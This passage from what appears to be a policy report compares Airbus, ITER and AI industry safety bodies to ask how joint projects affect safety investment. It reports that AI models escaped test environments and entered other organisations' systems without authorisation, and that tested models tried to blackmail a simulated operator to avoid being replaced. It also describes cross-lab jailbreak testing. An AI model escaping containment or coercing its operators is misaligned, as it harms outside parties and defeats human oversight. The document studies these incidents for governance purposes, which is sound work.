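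Boeing's own documents are stronger evidence. According to an internal email from 2013, the company planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing did not report this result to its customers or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and was not legally required to.

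Competition is only part of the explanation. Works in Progress notes that many people trace Boeing's decline to 1997, when it bought its rival McDonnell Douglas and adopted much of that company's management philosophy. The merger left only two big makers of airliners, and the race models predict more care when fewer firms compete. But the models leave out the possibility that a merged firm inherits the worse of two cultures.

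The MAX also does not show that a consortium would have been safer. Boeing designed it while racing against the A320neo, and by then Airbus was also a single company. Two companies and two crashes with the same cause are far too small a sample for judging forms of ownership.

### Certification as a floor

An airliner needs a certificate from an outside authority before it can carry passengers, so neither company decides alone how safe its aircraft must be. The main authorities are the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. They require wings to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006 an A380 wing fell short in a test. Strengthening it could add weight, which could trigger penalty clauses in sales contracts. EASA responded that "the fixed rule is 1.50", and the FAA agreed, according to EU Referendum (2006), a blog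 hostile to the project.

The French state owned about 15 percent of EADS at the time, but the wing still didn't get an exemption. A government with a stake in an AI consortium would face a similar conflict of interest, which would be easier to handle if a separate regulator applied a fixed standard. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the 1.5 rule.

The MAX had a certificate too. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf, and the House committee found that some had failed to pass on important information. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought it delegated too much certification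 to industry. A regulator of a consortium that included every leading AI lab might have to delegate even more, because most of the people who understood the models would work for the consortium.

Both makers have to meet the same legal minimum for safety, so a safe record does not show how much either would spend if there were no minimum. Researchers would need to know what each spent beyond it, and the old Airbus partnership did not publish even its total costs. Airbus therefore offers almost no evidence on whether shared ownership raises or lowers safety investment.

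The Airbus case offers more evidence on decision speed. Béteille could change the A300's engine and size quickly because he had the authority and most partners kept their share of the work. Decisions stalled when they would have taken jobs or control away from a partner, as with forming a single company, adopting a common design program and agreeing on the A380 recovery plan. An AI consortium with a strong director might therefore halt a training run quickly, since every member would lose the same few weeks. But moving all safety testing to the member that did it best could take years, because the other members would have to give up their testing teams.

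## ITER: seven members and an outside nuclear regulator

ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could be a practical source of energy. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together and will share the scientific results equally, so no member gains by finishing ahead of another. Airbus's partners also shared a project, but they had to compete with Boeing for sales. ITER also has to satisfy the French nuclear regulator, which in 2022 refused to let it start joining the reactor's main parts.

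### Who pays and who decides

Europe bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 percent each, mostly through in-kind contributions rather than money, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each member's "Domestic Agency" orders parts from industry and delivers them to the central ITER Organization for assembly. Like workshare at Airbus, this gives every member's companies some of the work.

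The founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), created a Council of all seven members that normally meets twice a year. The members must agree unanimously on the total budget, changes to the cost shares and the choice of director-general, who heads the central organisation. On most other matters they try to reach consensus and vote only if that fails, with votes weighted by contribution. The director-general is responsible for safety and for the quality of every part. But the members' agencies hold the contracts with suppliers, so this responsibility covers parts that the central organisation did not buy and cannot easily change.

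As at Airbus, a member that pays for a better component may get back only its own share of the savings. A member with a 9.1 percent share would then recover an extra €1 million only if the project saved at least €11 million. Europe, which has a larger share, would need the project to save at least €2.2 million.

### A change to the vacuum vessel

ITER's vacuum vessel, the doughnut-shaped steel chamber in which fusion will take place, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors weighing 440 tonnes each. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, Bernard Bigot, who became director-general that year, 2015, used the vessel to explain how ITER was losing time. Europe was then making seven sectors and South Korea two. The two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, and each had to build its own trial pieces.

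Suppose the central engineers need to move an opening in the vessel by a few centimetres. They send the new drawing to the European and Korean agencies, which ask their contractors how much the change will cost and how long it will take. One contractor may accept a drawing that the other sends back. The new opening no longer lines up with neighbouring parts, so the agencies supplying those parts must go through the same exchange with their own contractors. If an agency refuses to pay for a change it did not ask for, the dispute may have to wait months for the next Council meeting. Any compromise that alters the drawing must then go back to the agencies and their contractors.

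The engineering might take a few weeks, and negotiation takes up the rest of the time because the people who decide the vessel's design do not control the money for building it. Bigot described an "almost endless to-and-fro" that had already cost ITER tens of millions of euros.

### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

The treaty requires regular outside assessments of ITER's management. In the third, in 2013, assessors led by the former laboratory director William Madia warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. They found that the central organisation and the agencies were working largely independently. Their recommendations included a new director-general, far fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule and a "nuclear safety culture".

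Poor management added to the problems caused by the treaty. Osamu Motojima, then director-general, insisted on consensus and relied on a small circle of staff outside the normal management structure, according to people quoted in Science's *New Review Slams Fusion Project's Management* (2014). Some agencies also had internal problems. Consultants hired by the European Parliament called decision-making at Europe's agency "cumbersome" and concluded that the agency had not been fit to operate when it became autonomous in 2007 (Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013)).

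The Council unanimously accepted all the recommendations in February 2014, but Bigot did not take over until March 2015, almost a year and a half after the assessment. He received more authority over the project, including senior appointments. According to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, only his choice of two deputies still needed the Council's approval. A new Executive Project Board brought him together with the heads of the agencies. He also got a reserve fund to pay for design changes, so an agency with a 9.1 percent share no longer had to bear the full cost of a change that mainly helped the others.

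The reforms left the treaty's unanimity rules and the in-kind contributions in place. In 2016 independent reviewers found Bigot's new schedule feasible but thought it unrealistic to expect the extra €4.6 billion it required, according to Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost* (2016). The Council told him to keep to the schedule without spending more than the seven members could afford, although their budget cycles differed.

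### Nineteen years of slippage

When the members signed the treaty in 2006, they expected ITER to start operating in 2016 and construction to cost €5 billion, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The later dates come from Nuclear Engineering International's report of a 2016 interview with Bigot and from *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025) by Pietro Barabaschi, director-general since 2022.

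| Plan | First operation | Full fusion operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Not given |
| Before the 2016 revision | 2020 | 2023 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2035 | Starts in 2039, reaches its main energy target in 2044 |

Between ITER's last two plans, from 2016 and 2024, the start of full fusion operation slipped by four years and first operation slipped by ten. The ten-year figure overstates the setback because first operation in the 2016 plan meant a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine. The 2024 plan drops that test and begins with a research programme.

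In late November 2026, ITER lowered the seventh of nine reactor modules into place. Each module consists of a vessel sector, its heat shield and two magnets. ITER expects to install the last two modules by spring 2027. The project is about six months ahead of the 2024 plan, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), but that plan is much easier to beat than the earlier ones.

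ITER's total cost is hard to establish because members contribute in kind and each agency pays its own suppliers. Voltgrid News puts the whole project at €22 billion, but *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, so the two estimates must cover different things.

### The regulator says no

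Fusion makes the inside of a reactor radioactive, and ITER will use large quantities of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. French nuclear law therefore applies. The regulator, called ASN until 2025 and ASNR since, set several "hold points", stages that ITER may not begin without its permission. ITER applied in February 2021 for permission to assemble the reactor. ASN (2022) refused in a letter of 25 January, for these reasons:

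- ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the limit used in designing the plant.
- Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for how materials become radioactive over time.
- The shielding design was unfinished, although more shielding would put more weight on the building.
- ITER was very uncertain about how much radioactive material could come loose in an accident.
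- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight, the most extreme earthquake, and damage such as the concrete base coming away from some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two vessel sectors on site were the wrong shape, so the planned methods of welding and inspecting them might not work.

ASN had allowed ITER to pour the concrete base in 2014, on condition that ITER later prove the base could carry everything placed on it. ITER could not prove this while the weight of the reactor was still changing. ASN recommended a thorough design review with outside experts. In the meantime, it urged ITER to avoid any hard-to-reverse work on the misshapen sectors.

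ITER interpreted the hold as a ban on welding. In *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022), ITER's head of safety and quality called such holds a usual part of the process, described the faults in the sectors as "limited", and said the schedule had not been affected. In May 2022, ITER lowered one of the sectors into the reactor pit.

ITER had to take the sector out again in 2023. Tests had found that corrosion cracks were causing leaks in the pipes that cool the heat shields. Barabaschi said that the module had to come apart for the pipes anyway, so there was no point in repairing the sector in the pit (World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*). ITER announced both defects in November 2022, more than a year after staff first detected problems, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements*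 (2023). "There is no scandal here," Barabaschi said. In its report for 2022, ASN found "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sectors, and stressed that ITER needed to provide information promptly and fully.

Workers rebuilt the edges of the sectors by adding metal and machining it to shape. They also removed about 11 kilometres of cooling pipe from the heat shields and ground off a tonne of silver coating, in case it still held traces of the chlorine that had contributed to the cracks. ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) reports that they finished repairing the shields in July 2026 and the sectors in September. Assembly had already restarted in September 2024, almost two years after ITER announced the defects.

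### What the hold cost

The hold itself has delayed ITER very little so far. ITER could not have welded two sectors together in 2022, because only one was in the pit when the defects stopped the work. It has since decided to position all nine sectors before welding any of them, so it will not need permission until about the middle of 2027. ASNR reported that ITER planned to apply again in 2026. If ASNR refuses, the hold could delay the project substantially, because the welding must be complete before ITER resumes installing equipment inside the vessel, which it plans to do in early 2029.

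For the same reason, the hold probably did not prevent a disastrous weld in 2022. Its main effect was to make ITER do the missing safety work. Barabaschi reports that ITER has since submitted new documents on radiation protection and the reactor's support structure.

ITER also now plans to prove that the reactor is safe in stages, using what it learns in each phase of operation to justify the next. ASN called this appropriate for an experimental machine but warned of an industrial risk. If early design choices later make it impossible to show that full operation is safe, the members will have paid for a reactor they cannot fully use. By then they would probably also press the regulator much harder to approve full operation.

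### Vetoes over money and vetoes over safety

An ITER member can block a budget increase for any reason, including an election at home or a dislike of how the others spend money. So any one of the seven can stop better shielding if it needs a larger total budget.

Control over funding can also help safety. According to the editorial *Iterative processes*, the United States withheld 12 percent of its ITER funding in 2014 until the project carried out every recommendation of the 2013 assessment, including the one on nuclear safety culture. But this depended on one government choosing to use its funding this way.

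ASNR, which pays for none of the work, has a narrower veto that it applies at stages fixed in advance. It explains each refusal, so ITER knows what to fix. The members can't vote to override it, because the treaty requires ITER to obey the relevant French safety laws despite its legal immunities as an international organisation. Council decisions on safety and licensing also need Europe's agreement. France had campaigned to host ITER and wanted it finished, yet a French authority stopped it. As with the A380's wing, it helped that the people applying the safety rule weren't managing the investment.

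An outside regulator can be flexible. In April 2026 ASNR agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules that came from fission reactors, where pressure is the main load on the vessel (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026). The main loads in ITER are electromagnetic. The vessel still has to meet nuclear safety requirements. The ITER Council welcomed the decision because it would save time and money (ITER, 2026), which is also a reason to watch such exemptions carefully.

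### Bad governance or a hard machine?

Part of the nineteen-year slip came from a schedule that was unrealistic from the start. Bigot called the earlier plan, with first operation in 2020, "totally unrealistic", and the assessors' call for a realistic schedule also suggests this. But members had a reason to accept optimistic dates, since all seven would have had to approve more money for a longer and more expensive plan.

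Governance probably explains much of the time lost before 2015. By then the first date had already slipped by several years, and the central organisation and the agencies were still arguing over design changes. The Council blamed the failure of the 2016 plan on the pandemic, the difficulty of making and assembling first-of-a-kind parts, and the defects (ITER). The Council supervised the project, so it had some reason to prefer technical explanations. Using two makers for one vessel made it harder to get matching edges, but nobody has shown that this caused the faults, and a company with a single owner could also buy pipes that corrode.

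Dividing the work among the members helped in at least one case. Barabaschi reports that before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of the superconducting strand used in ITER's most powerful magnets. ITER used almost 700 tonnes, which would have taken 47 years to produce at that rate. Nine suppliers working for six agencies delivered it in about eight years.

The 2024 plan changed the vessel's lining from beryllium to tungsten. Beryllium is toxic, and a beryllium lining would have trapped tritium. But tungsten can contaminate the fusion fuel and cool it, so ITER needs more heating equipment and a new system for coating the walls. Factories had already finished more than half of the blocks that support the lining, so engineers had to adjust the thickness of the panels to fit the existing blocks. A single owner would have faced the same problems, though with fewer contracts to renegotiate.

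CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that some people want to copy for AI, avoids much of the negotiation that ITER needs. E&E News' *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on* points out that CERN's members pay mainly in cash, whereas ITER's contribute parts. CERN's council takes most decisions by majority vote, and the laboratory's own staff design its accelerators and place most of the contracts. If they change a magnet, they can pay for it from a common budget. But CERN had also been building accelerators for decades before its largest one, while ITER had to create an organisation and a new kind of machine at the same time. The comparison suggests that ITER's structure wasted time, but because of this difference in experience it can't show how much.

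### Safety without a race

ITER's members were not competing against a rival or for customers, but the project still asked to assemble a nuclear reactor before it had finished designing the shielding. The need to meet published dates and satisfy governments may have had some of the same effects as competition. In its report for 2025, ASNR still complained that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety work and was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many design changes.

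The long delays did not automatically lead to safety work either. More than fourteen years passed between the treaty and the application to assemble the reactor. That was enough time to draw accurate radiation maps, but much of it was spent negotiating and making parts.

The members would have needed most of the expensive repairs they paid for even if they had cared only about the science, because a reactor with leaking pipes and sectors that don't fit together will not work. The radiation maps and the shielding are better evidence about safety investment, because they mainly protect workers and the public. ITER's work on them fell short until the regulator refused permission. ITER does not publish its safety spending separately, so nobody can say whether a single owner would have spent more.

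For a joint AI project, this suggests that ending the race would remove one reason to neglect safety but leave others. An outside authority with a veto could compensate for some of these, but it would have to use the veto earlier than ASN did. An unfinished fusion reactor is harmless during a dispute with the regulator, whereas OpenAI's models escaped during training. The regulator would therefore have to impose the equivalent of ITER's hold before a dangerous training run begins, when it would have no finished model to test.

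## Joint safety bodies formed by AI companies

None of the joint safety bodies that AI companies have set up so far can block work on a model the way a regulator can stop ITER from starting to weld its reactor together. The companies share information, jointly fund a little research, test each other's models and agree on standards, but each still builds its own AI and decides when to release it.

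### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes advice on topics like how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and gives the companies' safety staff a regular place to meet.

In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The money was for researchers outside the companies, mainly to develop tests for dangerous abilities and ways to provoke models into misbehaving. American nuclear operators pay most of INPO's annual budget of about $110 million. If the Forum's four founders had split the first $10 million equally, without the donors, each would have made a single payment of $2.5 million. Published tests help every lab, including those that paid nothing, so free-riding could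 explain why the fund is so small. But the companies may instead have preferred to fund their own safety teams, and the fund's size alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as tricks that get past a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to misuse models, and worrying new capabilities. The Forum does not publish what they exchange. The clearest public example is from April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers. Each of the three has a commercial interest in stopping this, so the example is weak evidence of whether they would also share information that mainly protects other people. Responsible Care, too, seems to have done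 more to prevent accidents that hurt its own members than to cut pollution.

Accidents during testing are a harder case. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models escaped the test environment. All three belong to the Forum and made these disclosures more than a year after signing its agreement. Perhaps nobody warned the others in time, the labs did not act on the warnings they received, or the escapes happened too close together for a warning to help. An outsider could tell which explanation is right only if the Forum published when it passed on each warning, even with the details removed.

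### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including simulated ones about making drugs and planning terrorist attacks. All the tested models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced.

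OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, worked better on the Claude models than on OpenAI's o3. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

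These results support the argument for keeping separate safety teams and sharing their findings. A lab is likely to test for faults it has already thought of, while a rival's team brings different tests and has no reason to be lenient. The exchange was also cheap, and neither company could free-ride because each paid its own testers and received the other's work in return.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested models that the other had already released, so a bad result could lead to improvements in the next model but could not delay the one tested. Neither company had to repeat the tests. Unless a contract or law guarantees access, a company can test a rival's model only if the rival allows it. Around the time of the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

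### A standards authority modelled on the brokers' regulator

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to set standards for frontier AI. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and did not want a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful systems before their release. Hassabis wrote that its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because it would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

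Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the government to take part in their joint safety body. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. By late September they had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

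The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt it has enough resources.

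Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models crossed a capability threshold set by the Authority. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. The Authority was still being planned, according to the reports from late September.

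Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA is weakest on this point. The law generally requires firms that trade securities for the American public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and an expelled broker loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI lab that disliked a ruling by the Authority could resign and continue releasing models. INPO, the nuclear operators' body, also relies on persuasion first, but a regulator can close a plant if persuasion fails.

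Even FINRA's legal powers have not always been enough. In 2009 an internal review found that its examiners had failed to pursue warnings about a multibillion-dollar fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford, partly because they thought the certificates he sold were outside their jurisdiction. The Authority could make a similar mistake if, for example, it based its threshold on the computing power used in training and a dangerous model fell just below it.

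Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his view, everyone agrees that AI needs guardrails, and the dispute is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. The cost of testing partly supports his complaint. If the Authority required tests that cost $5 million per model, that would add half a percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, and 50 percent for one that took $10 million. The three founding companies could exempt small developers by setting the threshold high enough, but they would then be choosing which of their competitors had to pay.

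A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The three founders of the Authority already belong to the Forum, and certification is probably the best reason for them to create a separate body. The Forum gives advice, whereas an Authority that certified auditors and published the results could make it embarrassing, and perhaps expensive, for a lab to go without an audit.

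### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits and to meet regularly to develop safety standards. In early December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

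| What each company agreed to have | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
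| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has no penalties, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so in Gan's model faster racing would cancel part of its benefit.

The accord has some advantages over the Authority. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a public-private regulator, both signed it. Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to" (IANS, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*, 2026), though an agreement that must suit everyone tends to require only what the least willing signatory will accept. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David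 Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

The board committee may matter because directors who have received an auditor's written warning can hardly claim later that they did not know. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where several of the AI companies are also incorporated. The court let the case go ahead, noting among other things that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and the two sides settled for $237.5 million. A director of an AI company therefore has a personal reason to take an auditor's report seriously, though that reason is stronger for dangers that would cost shareholders money than for harm that would fall on everyone else.

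The audits may be less demanding than they sound. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the signatories did not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them, but she is right about the omission. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, limit the audit to its strongest areas, and receive a favourable report. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset its client.

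The government has some informal influence. In October the task force told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A company that expects this may invest more now, either to prepare for a strict law or to persuade Congress that no law is needed. A company that invests to avoid a law could cut back once legislation seems less likely.

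### The dispute over antitrust law

American law is much more permissive of shared safety tests than of an agreement to slow down. The 2026 debate was over whether labs need new legal protection for either.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that the senators had secured a place for an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described the chances of Congress passing any AI proposal by the end of the year as slim. As described, the exemption would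 not have protected a joint pause.

The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that it removes legal doubt when labs have to act quickly. A security team that learns how a model escaped should be able to call its counterparts at other labs immediately. If the company's lawyers first have to consider the risk of triple damages, the warning may arrive days late. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 2015, when it gave companies an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

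But the same episode also supports the view that labs don't need an antitrust waiver. In 2014, a year before Congress acted, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information. Technical details about a virus are very different from prices or production plans, and so are the details of a model's escape, as long as the labs leave out their release dates. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared their work with the way airlines help each other.

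Opponents of an exemption also worry that companies would abuse it. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In 1980, for example, makers of the steel pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe in its model electrical code. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the largest steel-pipe maker could be liable under antitrust law. Developers of open AI models could make a similar complaint if a standards body wrote tests that their models could never pass, for reasons unrelated to danger, but a broad exemption might leave them without a legal case.

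Another expert objected to letting the agencies weigh lost competition against greater safety at all. The Supreme Court arguably ruled this out in the 1978 engineers' case, and an agency that did it for safety would find it hard to refuse to do it for other social goals. Many of the experts preferred guidance, which the agencies could withdraw if it worked badly. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This process could suit the Standards Authority, whose founders have months to prepare, much better than a security team with an urgent warning.

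Officials in the Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360. They have a point about joint slowdowns, because the labs that are ahead when everyone slows down are likely to stay ahead, and would keep their customers while spending less on research. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The reply is that a slowdown can protect the public as well as the leaders' profits, and that the leaders' gain does not make the danger any smaller. A law that set the same limits for every lab would avoid the antitrust problem, but the administration has opposed one.

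In a lawsuit reported on 21 September, customers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Nine days before that report, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon supported. Lehane also said that three of the companies had been talking about safety for several weeks. A plaintiff could argue that competitors who meet privately and then publicly endorse the same restraint have in effect agreed to it, and that subscribers keep paying the same price for models that improve more slowly.

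The companies have a good defense because, under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, a complaint has to contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. OpenAI's two pauses each followed an escape, and Anthropic delayed its next model only in November, which looks more like separate decisions than a common plan. The plaintiffs would also have to show what better models subscribers would have had by now, which is hard because those models never existed.

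The lawsuit may still affect safety before any court rules on it. A lab's lawyers could advise its executives not to discuss delays with competitors, or even not to praise a competitor's delay in public. The lab could still pause alone, but it would be harder to learn whether others were likely to follow. The carmakers' cases show why such talks should still face legal scrutiny, since competitors can also use them to agree to do less.

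### Who can decide, and who can refuse

| | Who decides | Who pays | What members disclose | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The member companies | Members; donors also gave to the safety fund | Threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities, to each other | Only the developer |
| Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic | The two companies | Each paid its own testers | Both published their results | Only the developer, and the models were already out |
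| Standards Authority (planned) | Not settled | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Incidents, under rules still to be written | Not settled |
| White House Accord | Each company, on dates agreed with the task force | Each company | Audit reports to its own board; incidents to the government | The company's managers or board |

Under all the existing arrangements, the developer keeps the release decision, so none of them slows down an emergency stop. But the other members also cannot prevent a developer from taking a risk. The Authority could be an exception if its members agreed in advance not to release a model that failed its tests. They would have to draft that agreement carefully, because antitrust courts look most closely at rules that let competitors hold back each other's products.

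Under the Accord, each company pays for its own auditors, so none can free-ride on the others, but they may each pay for much the same tests. Research that would help all of them most needs joint funding, and so far the main public sign of such funding is the Forum's fund. If members of the Authority paid dues based on their revenue or computing power, as nuclear operators pay according to their reactors, it could build tests on a scale that the fund could not. Hassabis's remark about "substantial" funding suggests that he sees this, but nobody has yet published a budget.

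### How to tell whether safety investment rises

By the end of January the six signatories should be able to name an auditor, an internal team and a board committee. This would be weak evidence of new investment, because a company with a large safety staff can meet the second commitment by renaming an existing team. The Accord is more likely to increase safety work at a company that had done little before, so the number of people each company hires or moves to this work would be more useful to know than whether the team exists.

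Researchers would also need a comparison group. Suppose the signatories raised the safety share of their computing power from 6 to 9 percent in a year, while similar companies outside the Accord went from 5 to 7 percent. The signatories' share would have risen by 3 percentage points and the others' by 2, so the Accord could explain at most about 1 point of the increase, and less if the signatories were already planning to do more. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum but did not sign, are possible but weak comparisons, because Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic. Signatories and non-signatories would also have to report their spending in the same units, which they do not do now.

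Individual decisions may provide better evidence sooner. If an auditor found a fault and the company then held back a model it had been about to release, the delay would be an investment that the Accord plausibly caused. Similarly, the Forum would plausibly have caused an investment if a warning shared through it led a lab to close a gap in its test environment before any of the lab's own models had used the gap. For the Authority, useful evidence would be a standard that at least one founder did not already meet, with a deadline for that founder to comply.

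## Proposals to build frontier AI in a joint project

Several researchers and think tanks want companies or countries to go beyond joint safety bodies and build frontier models together. Many of these plans are called "CERN for AI", but their aims differ. Some would replace the race between American labs with a single project. Others would give Europe and other middle-sized economies a frontier lab of their own, which would at first be one more competitor.

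### Replacing the leading labs or adding another

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a project that would start with a few companies and countries and eventually lead the field. Members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to keep out a hostile state. Next they would pool their safety research and agree on how to test models and how much risk to accept. They would combine their work on making models more capable only after that. Companies could join gradually. For example, one might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 percent.

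This order puts safety work early, but Brundage also expects the project to move computing power from automated safety research to capability research in the later stage, which he calls the most dangerous. The share of computing power used for safety could therefore fall just as the models become harder to control.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies. The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get access according to what they pay. It would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining frontier projects, perhaps because chipmakers would sell their best chips only to it. Belfield expects the cost to reach hundreds of billions of dollars and admits that the F-35 is notorious for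 running late and over budget.

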